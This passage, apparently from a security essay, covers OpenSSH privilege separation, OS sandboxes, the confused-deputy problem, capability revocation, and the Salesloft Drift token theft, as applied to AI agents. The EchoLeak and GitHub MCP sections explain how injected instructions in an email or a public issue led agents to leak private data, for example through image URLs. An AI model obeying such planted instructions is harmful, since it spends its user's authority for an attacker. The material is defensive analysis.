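A client normally has 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the kernel interrupts sshd to run a function called a signal handler. In the affected versions, this handler wrote a log message, which on Linux systems with the GNU C library involves allocating and releasing memory. If the interruption came while sshd was itself allocating or releasing memory, the handler worked with half-updated records of memory use, which an attacker could exploit to run code.

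Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the right instant, and six to eight hours to get root on a 32-bit Debian system. When the developers released the fix, they believed the attack was possible on 64-bit systems, but nobody had demonstrated it. OpenBSD was safe because its handler used a different logging function, written for use during interruptions.

The developers had fixed the bug after Mark Dowd reported it in 2006, but a revision of the logging code in October 2020 accidentally reintroduced it by removing the line that kept the handler safe. Qualys still described OpenSSH as "near-flawless" apart from this slip. Privilege separation had reduced the amount of code in which a mistake can give an attacker root access, but this bug was in the privileged code that remained.

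One way to shrink the remainder is to keep unneeded code out of the privileged process. In the original design, the monitor and the child were copies of one large program. The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller began to change this in May 2024, some weeks before Qualys published. Miller explained in *Splitting sshd* (2024) that he aimed to put all the privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code.

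OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) reduced sshd to a small program that only listens for connections and moved everything else to a second program, sshd-session, which runs once per connection. The release also fixed the regreSSHion vulnerability and removed the last support for disabling privilege separation. *Release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code to a third program, sshd-auth, which the system unloads after login.

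Separate programs also solve a problem with inherited memory. A forked process starts with a copy of its parent's memory, including any secrets, and has to erase what it shouldn't have, which is easy to get wrong. In 2016 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero pointed out that fragments of the private host key could, in theory, remain in memory that the child inherits. A process that loads a new program starts with fresh memory.

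In OpenBSD's source code of February 2026, the process that serves the user after login did not yet have this protection. It was still a fork of the monitor, so it had to replace the private keys itself. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (2024), Miller had said that the final step would be to make this process a separate program.

Containment may matter more now than in 2003. OpenSSH's developers wrote in August 2026 that they had received many security reports from AI models or people using them. In several cases, a second researcher independently found a bug that an AI tool had already identified, so the developers inferred that attackers could probably find such bugs too.

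### Sandboxes that a process can only tighten

Changing the child's user ID and locking it in an empty directory still leaves it free to make system calls, including those that open network connections. A bug in the kernel's handling of any of these calls could let the child escape. OpenSSH's developers therefore added a sandbox that further limits what the child can do through system calls, and turned it on by default around 2012. The mechanism differs between operating systems, but in each case the process applies the restriction to itself and no system call can undo it, so there is no counterpart to the saved user ID.

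On FreeBSD, a process that enters Capsicum's capability mode can no longer reach files by their path or other computers by their address. It can still use the file descriptors it already has, and open files inside a directory for which it has a descriptor. It can reduce what each descriptor permits, for example from reading and writing to reading only, but never extend it. The process cannot leave capability mode, and its child processes start in the same mode. A process outside the sandbox can still pass it new descriptors one at a time, just as OpenSSH's monitor passes a terminal.

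On OpenBSD, a program calls pledge with a list of the kinds of operation it will need from then on, such as reading files or using the network. Later calls can only shorten the list. If the process attempts anything not on the list, the kernel normally kills it. A forked child inherits the list, but a new program started by the process runs without pledge restrictions unless the process has also set a list for new programs. A careful developer therefore either sets that second list or leaves out the permission to start programs.

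On Linux, a process can use seccomp to install a filter that the kernel applies to each later system call the process makes. The process can add filters but not remove them, and when filters give different results, the kernel applies the strictest. Forked children inherit the filters, as does any new program they start.

Because programs inherit these filters, an ordinary user could have installed one that makes the setuid call report success without doing anything, and then started a setuid-root program under it. The program would have kept running as root after its attempt to drop privileges silently failed, much as sendmail did. Linux therefore requires an unprivileged process to set the no_new_privs flag before it installs a filter. Once the flag is set, starting a setuid program no longer confers the privileges of the file's owner. A process cannot clear the flag, and all its descendants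 inherit it. The flag also stops a process that has permanently dropped root from regaining it by running the setuid program again.

For years, if sshd failed to turn on seccomp or no_new_privs for its sandbox, it logged the error and continued anyway, so that it would run on systems that lacked these features. Since release 10.4, in July 2026, sshd stops if either fails. In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues had recommended that programs do the same when they fail to change identity.

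Files that the process opened before entering the sandbox usually stay usable, as they do after a change of user ID. The process should therefore close or erase anything it should no longer have access to, then enter the sandbox, and only then read the untrusted data.

### Coding agents in sandboxes

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's machine, for instance to test a program or install a library. If a prompt injection leads an agent to run a command, that command runs with the developer's own privileges unless something restricts it. By late 2025, several widely used coding agents could run their commands in one-way sandboxes.

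OpenAI's Codex used Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandbox, and on Linux it combined seccomp with Landlock, which lets a process restrict its own access to files. In Codex's usual mode, commands could write only inside the project's directory and temporary folders and had no network access. Anthropic's Claude Code offered a sandbox that also used Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux used bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the system. Sandboxed commands could reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checked each address against a list. The code editor Cursor introduced sandboxed commands on macOS in the same period.

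In each case the restriction covers the command and any programs it starts. A malicious installation script can't lift the restriction.

General-purpose assistants had less protection. Pirch and colleagues studied four OpenClaw-style agents and excluded coding agents because those control their execution environment more tightly. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, roughly as in sshd before 2002. Only NemoClaw, which launches the whole agent inside a sandbox, received the study's full mark for sandboxing. IronClaw let the tools it ran directly access only a working folder and a list of approved web addresses, but it did not restrict the tools it reached through an external tool server.

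Developers often need exceptions, since a build may have to download a library or write outside the project. A running command can't leave its sandbox, so the runtime, which stays outside, has to make the exception. In Codex, the model could request to run a particular command without the sandbox, and the runtime would pass the request to the user. In Claude Code, the model could request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The retry went through the normal permission rules, and administrators could disable such retries with a setting. For network access, the proxy could prompt the user about an unfamiliar address and leave the rest of the sandbox in place.

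The exception therefore goes to a new process, as the user's privileges do in OpenSSH. But strangers influence a coding agent most through the model's context. An injection in a web page or project file stays there after the model reads it, and the same model writes both the command and the request for an exception. OpenSSH discards the exposed child before any process gains the user's privileges, whereas the coding agent keeps its exposed context and relies on the user to notice that a command is harmful. The user has to decide just after an attempt has failed, when approving the next one is the quickest way to get the work done.

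## The confused deputy: authority used for the wrong party

A program can misuse its authority without an attacker taking it over, just by doing its normal job on a file that the wrong person picked. Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, named this fault in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which briefly describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A deputy here is a program that acts for others and holds authority from more than one source.

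### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler from a system directory named SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also used a file in SYSX, named STAT, to keep statistics on which language features people used. For this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A customer learned this name and supplied it as the name of the debugging file. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it open BILL for writing, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

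Hardy considers and rejects several checks the compiler could have made. It could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

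Changing the operating system's rules worked no better. Each clause that allowed another kind of access opened holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke working ones. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. In Hardy's view, it became wrong when somebody granted the license, although the code had not changed. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

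### Ambient authority

The compiler could write to the customer's files because the customer had started it, and to SYSX because of the license. Its programmers intended it to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the license for statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority it was using.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. For example, when a program calls `open` on Unix, it supplies a file name, and the kernel checks the process's user and group IDs to decide whether to allow access.

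Alice's email assistant also has ambient authority, because it sends every message with her mailbox login, whether Alice or a stranger's email prompted it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* warns that delegating to agents through identity alone always involves some ambient authority.

Tymshare's first fix was a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it tried to open BILL under the customer's authority, the request would fail. The print command lpr does much the same when it temporarily becomes user 1000 to open that user's file. But some of Tymshare's programs needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files.

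### A name that carries its own permission

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. The compiler would have its own capability for STAT, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Knowing the file's name would not help, because the compiler would no longer open files by name.

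UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives the Unix equivalent, in which the caller opens the file and passes the compiler a file descriptor. Unix users do this whenever they redirect a program's output to a file. The command shell opens the file with the user's permissions, and the program receives only the descriptor. If Tymshare's compiler had taken its debugging file this way, opening BILL would have failed before the compiler started.

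A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues point out that it might collect several capabilities and try each one until something works, which recreates the original problem. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for.

### How long the compiler needed its license

The compiler held its license permanently but needed it only to write its own statistics. Tymshare could have turned the license on only for that step, a form of time-limited elevation. This would have protected BILL if the compiler always opened the customer's file while the license was off. But if it opened both files together at start-up, with the license on, the attack would still have worked.

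A narrower license would not have been enough either. If it had covered only STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. In a simplified version of the story told by Miller and colleagues, the compiler's job includes writing to BILL, so it has exactly the privilege it needs, and the attack still succeeds.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, and a time limit controls when the program has it. Neither ties the authority to a purpose. Doing so requires attaching the authority to each request, so that the license applies when the compiler writes statistics and never when it writes debugging output.

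### When the check comes before the use

Checking each request separately can still fail if the program checks first and acts afterwards. The early version of lpr, which ran as root and relied on the call access, had this problem. Suppose user 1000 asks it to print /tmp/report:

1. lpr calls access with that name. The kernel looks at the real user ID, 1000, and reports that the user may read the file.
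2. The user replaces /tmp/report with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file, in this case a colleague's private one.
3. lpr calls open with the same name. The kernel follows the link, looks at the effective user ID, 0, and opens the private file.

The kernel returns the correct result both times, but the name refers to a different file the second time. Shortening the gap only lowers the odds of a successful attack, and the user can keep trying. Temporary privilege drops later closed this gap for lpr. Using a file descriptor also avoids the problem, because the descriptor still refers to the same open file even if someone changes what the name points to.

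Agents can have this gap as well, for instance when somebody rewrites a script after a person has approved running it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and putting relevant passages into a model's context. In 2025, Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal information from that context by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

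The email's instructions appeared to be meant for its human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could bring the email into the context along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without anyone clicking.

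Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The same paper describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A hidden instruction in an email could cause the agent to send data from the user's Gmail inbox to an attacker's website. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the user's computer might have no record of the transfer.

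In EchoLeak, Copilot used an employee's authority to read company data on behalf of an outsider who couldn't log in to Copilot. Ravia compares the model to a setuid program that a less privileged program uses to reach protected files.

Granting access for a shorter time would have helped little. Copilot needed read access at that moment to answer the employee's question, and the retrieved documents were already in the context when the model wrote its answer. Limiting access to that one question would have reduced how much could leak, but not prevented the leak. There was also no unusual tool to remove. As *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* notes, Copilot's ordinary answers also include images of this kind, so the attack broke confidentiality without making the agent do anything outside its normal range.

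Copilot did not separate outside mail from internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which analyzes the public reports of the attack without reproducing it, recommends that such assistants answer from internal sources by default and include outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it. With this default, the assistant may miss a relevant email from a customer. Employers could not have made this change themselves, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack.

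### A public issue and private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing a prompt injection, then took the role of the repository's owner and asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the injected issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The published details included the owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

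The agent reached GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents in a standard format. The server had no bug. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server worked on the user's account and so had access to the user's private data. The agent therefore used the user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the issue. Claude Desktop, the application running the agent, asked for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users had set it to always allow calls and no longer watched them.

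Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, calculate that a common type of GitHub token gave an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which could write, in every repository the user could access. Summarizing the issues required only two read-only tools in one repository. A token limited to reading that repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task might require writing code or using another repository.

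The narrower scope mattered more than the time limit. A token that covered every repository but expired after ten minutes could still have allowed the attack, because the agent followed the instructions in the issue while it was doing the task. Tokens that last for one task help here only if they also grant only the access that task needs.

Even a narrow token does not protect data the agent has already read. If the agent works on a private repository, gives up its access, and then reads public issues in the same session, the private code is still in its context and can leak. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep a record of the kinds of access it has had, even after that access ends, and refuse dangerous combinations. Invariant Labs suggested a simpler rule of one repository per session. That would have stopped this attack, but it rules out any task that involves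 two repositories.

### Is a model a confused deputy?

Hardy's customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler treated it like any other file name. The customer could not have told the compiler to search for secrets and publish them. In EchoLeak and the GitHub attack, the attacker also supplied the instruction.

Hardy's remedy of tying each operation to a specific capability is weaker for agents. A compiler's programmer can attach one capability to the line of code that writes statistics and another to the line that writes debugging output. A model has no such fixed lines, so if it has a capability to send Alice's mail and follows a stranger's instruction, it can use that capability for the stranger. Requiring the model to specify whose authority it is using would not help, because it could name Alice even when following the stranger's instruction.

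Capabilities can still limit what the model can access. An agent with a capability for only the public repository could not have opened the private ones, whatever instructions the issue contained. But this would not have protected the documents already in Copilot's context.

Some attacks on agents are closer to Hardy's case. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker supplies only information and the user's own request leads the agent to act on it. For example, a user may ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent may find a fake one. Dongol gives the example of an agent paying an invoice that lists the attacker as payee. Even a model that never obeys hidden instructions will pay the attacker. But if the attacker adds an instruction to make a second payment, that part of the attack works only if the model obeys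 it.

Several authors find Hardy's confused deputy a fitting comparison for AI agents. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* describes a medical assistant that leaks other patients' records, and blames tools that blindly trust the model. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) applies the term to a Meta support assistant that carried out permitted operations for whoever was talking to it, where a human support worker might have become suspicious and refused. A conventional check can work in cases like these. For instance, the medical tool can take the patient's identity from the login and ignore any other name the model supplies. The same check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the logged-in employee was entitled to read the documents.

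*Silent Egress* (2026) accepts the comparison with a reservation. In the classic case it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the user intended. The agent can't reliably tell whether an instruction came from the user or from a page the user asked it to fetch.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which make the database treat the input only as data.

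David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise treats the injection analogy as a poor guide to defence, but still uses it to describe the attacker's text. Hardy's comparison explains well whose authority an attacker uses, but it misleads anyone who expects his solution to work for language models too.

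David C also relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email Alice but cannot look up her account number or send mail in her name, so her assistant could not do either after opening the stranger's message. David C does not specify when the privileges should return. The safest reading is that they stay withdrawn for the rest of the session, because the message remains in the context after the assistant has finished the summary.

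## Revoking capabilities after they have been handed out

An agent given a capability for only one repository can't access the others, but the capability still works after the task ends unless somebody revokes it. Many researchers believed that capability systems couldn't support revocation. The owner of an ordinary file can withdraw access by deleting a user's name from the file's list of permitted users. A capability has no such list and works for whoever holds it. Nobody but the holder can remove it, not even the creator of the resource.

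Miller and colleagues call this belief the Irrevocability Myth. They quote a 2001 paper in which Chander, Dean and Mitchell describe revocation in such systems as "infeasible". Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can take back the capability itself, but argue that whoever granted it can make it useless. David Redell described how to do this in 1974.

### Redell's forwarder

Redell's idea is to hand out a capability for an intermediary instead of the resource. In Alice's case, the resource is her mailbox, and the procedure would run as follows:

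1. Alice's runtime creates two linked objects, a forwarder F and a switch R. Only R holds the capability for the mailbox.
2. The runtime gives F to the assistant and keeps R.
3. The assistant sends its requests to F, which passes them through R to the mailbox. To the assistant, F works just like the mailbox.
4. To revoke access, the runtime tells R to drop its reference to the mailbox. The assistant still has F, but requests to F no longer reach anything.

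Suppose the assistant has passed its access on to a calendar agent. The assistant never had a capability for the mailbox itself, so it could only pass on F. When R drops its reference, both agents lose access at once, and Alice doesn't need to know that the calendar agent exists. But she can't cut off the calendar agent alone unless the assistant put a second forwarder in front of F and passed that on instead.

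R could also have a setting that turns forwarding back on, which would make the drop temporary. But then every recipient of F would regain access, including any program that received it while an injection was steering the assistant. It is safer to leave the old forwarder disabled and give the assistant a new one.

A simple forwarder controls only the requests that pass through it. If the mailbox returns a direct capability for an attached file, the assistant can keep using that file after R has cut off access to the mailbox. Designers can prevent this with a membrane, which wraps every capability that passes through it in a separate forwarder tied to the same switch.

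Forwarders also add a step to every request. Miller and colleagues report that two capability-based operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced this overhead by recording where each chain of forwarders led. Revocation is harder when a program uses capabilities directly as memory references, as on the CHERI processor design. CHERI has "local" capabilities that a borrowing function can't keep after it returns, but the caller must first clear large amounts of memory where a copy might remain. Georges, Guéneau and colleagues consider this impractical and propose a more efficient method in *Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation using Uninitialized Capabilities*.

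The myth lasted even though the answer dates from 1974. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* attributes this to the way researchers analyzed access. They looked only at which program held which capability, so they missed what an intermediary like R might do with a request.

On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter objected that the 2003 paper answers each complaint about capabilities by extending the capability model. Peter Gutmann replied that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost any myth, whether or not the solutions work in practice. Redell's method did work in real operating systems. But Miller and colleagues concede that the myth about revocation is true if capabilities are like keys, which anyone can copy and hand on, and most web services now give agents something very close to a key.

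### Tokens, leases and macaroons

That key is usually an OAuth token. OAuth is the common web standard for letting one service act for a user on another without learning the user's password. The first service receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Most access tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

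With explicit revocation, the user or an administrator tells the issuer to cancel the token. Services that accept the token must then check for the cancellation, either by querying the issuer at every request or by downloading a list of cancelled tokens every few minutes. If the network fails, a service must either accept tokens that may have been cancelled or refuse everyone. A stolen copy works until somebody notices the theft and the cancellation reaches the service.

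No one has to decide to revoke a capability that expires on its own. Gray and Cheriton introduced expiry to distributed computing in *Leases* (1989) as a way to keep copies of files consistent. For a fixed term, a file server would not change a file without the approval of the client holding the lease. If the client crashed or the network failed, the server could wait until the term ran out. Short terms worked well in their tests, although the method depends on reasonably accurate clocks.

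A token with an expiry time stops working on schedule even if the issuer is unreachable, because the service checks the time against its own clock. A stolen copy works until it expires, and the owner can't bring that time closer after noticing the theft. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes the agent renew more often, and an agent that can't renew may have to stop halfway through a job.

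Macaroons let the holder of a token narrow it before passing it on. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for Alice's mailbox. Two restrictions turn it into a much weaker one:

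- s0 = HMAC(K, "Alice's mailbox")
- s1 = HMAC(s0, "send only to Bob")
- s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 11:00")

The assistant starts with s0. It can add both restrictions without contacting the mail service, then give the calendar agent s2 and the text of the restrictions. The mail service uses K to recompute the chain and then checks each restriction. The calendar agent can add further restrictions but can't remove the time limit, because that would require s1, which it can't calculate from s2.

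With macaroons, the delegating agent must add restrictions before it hands the token over, which it can do even during a network failure. Adding restrictions doesn't revoke tokens that already exist. A thief with a copy of s2 can write to Bob until 11:00, and a thief with s0 has all the access the assistant had. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another service at the time of use. That service can revoke the macaroon by refusing the proof, but the holder can't use the macaroon when the service is unreachable.

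### Comparing a one-hour token with a revocation list

Suppose the mail service issues Alice's assistant a token at 10:00, and a thief copies it at 10:10. If the token lasts one hour, it expires at 11:00. If it has no expiry, the mail service instead checks it against a list of cancelled tokens that it downloads every five minutes. The table shows when the thief's copy stops working.

| | Alice reports the theft at 10:20 | Alice reports it at 9:00 the next day | Alice reports it at 10:20, but the list is unreachable from 10:15 to noon |
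|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no list | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| No expiry, list | 10:25 at the latest | 9:05 the next day at the latest | Noon |
| One-hour token, list | 10:25 at the latest | 11:00 | 11:00 |

The last column applies if the mail service keeps using its old list while it can't download a new one. If it refused all mail instead, the thief and every honest user would lose access at about 10:15.

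Suppose a stolen capability expires after time L, somebody reports the theft after time D, and the revocation then takes time P to reach the service. The thief can use the capability for L with expiry alone, for D + P with a revocation list alone, and for the shorter of the two with both. Quiet thefts often go unreported for days or weeks, so expiry usually matters more.

A thief who also has the refresh token can use it to get a new access token every hour. A runtime should therefore keep the refresh token and give tools only the access token, much as OpenSSH's monitor keeps the host key and returns only signatures.

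### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of organizations. They had taken the tokens directly instead of going through the agent, so they didn't need prompt injection.

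According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations. They used the tokens from August 8 or earlier until at least August 18, according to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

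On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The stolen tokens had worked for about twelve days after the first known misuse. Google said the attacks stopped after the revocation. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that over 700 organizations were potentially affected, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

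That revocation covered only Salesforce. CyberScoop later counted 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to, and Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also had tokens for services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email integration on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens.

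Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing Drift's client keys, which it managed itself. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are passwords for programs. Salesloft couldn't revoke those, so each customer had to cancel them in each service.

The internet company Cloudflare was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the attack from its logs:

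| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| August 13–16 | They study how the account is organized and count its support cases |
| August 17 | They export the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

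The attackers could have completed the export with a one-hour token. But if they had held only a single access token that they couldn't renew, it would have expired during their days of preparation and interrupted them. The revocation on August 20 came three days too late to protect Cloudflare's support cases.

Revocation disrupted service for honest users too. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity there, and records stopped syncing between the two systems. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and restored it on September 16, so customers had no Drift chat agent on their websites between those dates.

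When Salesloft first revoked the Salesforce tokens, it asked customers to reconnect, which would have given Drift new tokens before anyone had confirmed that Drift was secure. The investigators' timeline of the intrusion runs past that request, to September 5. Salesloft did not report that anyone stole the new tokens, but customers who reconnected early took that risk. The lesson for temporary restrictions is to find the cause before restoring the privilege.

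### What revocation can't undo

After August 20, the attackers still had Cloudflare's support cases. Customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into their messages to support staff, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens, so Cloudflare had to cancel and replace each one. It found no sign that anyone had misused them, and it urged customers to replace any other credentials they had sent to support.

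Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce, was among the Drift victims and was itself breached later that year, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025). *Cybersecurity Alert*, from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, dates the unauthorized access to Salesforce data from October 23 to November 19. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that one of the attackers said the group had entered Gainsight with secrets from the Salesloft theft. If that is true, a credential copied in August still gave the attackers access two months after Salesloft had revoked the original tokens. The evidence is thin, consisting of the attacker's word and some matching software signatures.

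An attacker can also create new access while an old privilege still works. In Salesloft's GitHub account, the attackers added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Cancelling the credential they used to get in would not, by itself, remove the guest user or the workflows. An agent with administrative tools could do the same after an injection, for example by creating an API key or a rule that forwards Alice's mail. Anyone who revokes an agent's privileges therefore needs a record of what the agent created with them and what it stored in memory.

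Sent messages and completed changes are even harder to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, making a financial trade or deleting a database, and calls for stricter safeguards on the irreversible ones. Revocation suits reversible tasks best, because the user can discard a bad draft after withdrawing the privilege, but only a check before sending helps with an email to a stranger.

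Companies still leave powerful credentials active for long periods. FINRA reports that in June 2026, attackers used a compromised service-account credential to enter the systems of Klue, a business intelligence company, and stole its customers' OAuth tokens. *Klue supply chain attack* describes the credential as old and long active. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) identifies long-lived OAuth tokens as a common target for attackers, who use secrets stolen from software vendors to enter customers' systems.

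### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly delegate parts of a job to other agents. Alice's assistant might ask a calendar agent to arrange a trip, and the calendar agent might ask a booking agent to reserve a train. If Alice then cancels the assistant's access, the other two should lose theirs too. Whether they do depends on how each agent passed on its authority.

If all three agents use the same token, revoking it stops them all, but nobody can stop the booking agent alone. If each agent puts a forwarder in front of the next, any agent in the chain can cut off all the agents after it. Every request then passes through every earlier agent's forwarder, so the work is interrupted if any of those forwarders goes offline. Macaroons avoid these intermediaries. The mail service can cancel the original macaroon and refuse everything derived from it, and an expiry time set by the assistant also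 limits the booking agent.

OAuth normally uses token exchange, in which an agent gives its token to the issuer and receives a different one for the next agent. Karp and Miller (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, treat this as the main difference between OAuth tokens and other kinds of capability, and note that any capability system can add forwarders. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. It lets each implementation decide whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one.

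Even when tokens are short-lived, access can last much longer if agents can exchange them for tokens that expire later. Suppose the assistant's token expires at 11:00, and at 10:59 the assistant exchanges it for a one-hour token for the calendar agent. At 11:58 the calendar agent does the same for the booking agent, which now has access until 12:58. The issuer can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

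In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents receive permission to act. In their model, authority starts with a person and can only narrow as it passes between agents. They want the system to decide on each tool call separately, by checking who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the call came from. If that check uses current records, a revocation anywhere in the chain takes effect at the next call. They found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

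Surapani and colleagues also point out that delegation can branch and merge. The booking agent might receive permission to spend Alice's money from both the calendar agent and an expenses agent. If Alice revokes only the calendar agent's authority, the booking agent can still spend her money. Griffiths and Wade addressed this problem in 1976 for IBM's System R database. Under their proposed rule, users keep only the access they would have had if the revoked grant had never existed. Applying that rule to agents requires a record of every delegation, including those between companies.

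The service that carries out the action has to refuse it, because telling every agent in the chain to stop is unreliable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain each agent may pass requests along as an "unthinking router", and an agent under an attacker's influence could ignore the message.

Current standards provide parts of such a system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013) lets a program cancel its own token, and recommends that cancelling a refresh token also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval. The 2025 authorization rules for MCP tool servers, which build on OAuth, recommend short-lived access tokens and forbid a server from passing an agent's token on to another service. This ban prevents one token from spreading along a chain, but it doesn't specify how to end the separate tokens together.

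Work on revoking capabilities was still under way in 2026. *Delegation technologies* (Karp and Miller, 2026) discusses requirements that Alan Karp had drafted for the Decentralized Identity Foundation's task force on delegated authority for AI agents. Karp based them on an older list of six aspects of sharing and added a seventh, revocation.

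## Permissions granted to agents for one task

Time-limited elevation grants an agent permissions one task at a time, so they don't accumulate and there is less to revoke. Companies have long done this for a few powerful administrator accounts. Doing it for every employee and every task would take too much staff time, so most employees keep permissions that cover anything their job might involve. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions almost instantly.

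### From request to expiry

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) designed such a system for a fictional software company. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to summarize a page in Confluence, the company's internal wiki.

1. The runtime looks up the engineering department's ceiling, which is the most that any engineering task may receive. It contains thirteen permissions.
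2. A classifier, which is a separate model from the agent, reads the request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate.
3. Fixed rules break up dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and sending email outside the company.
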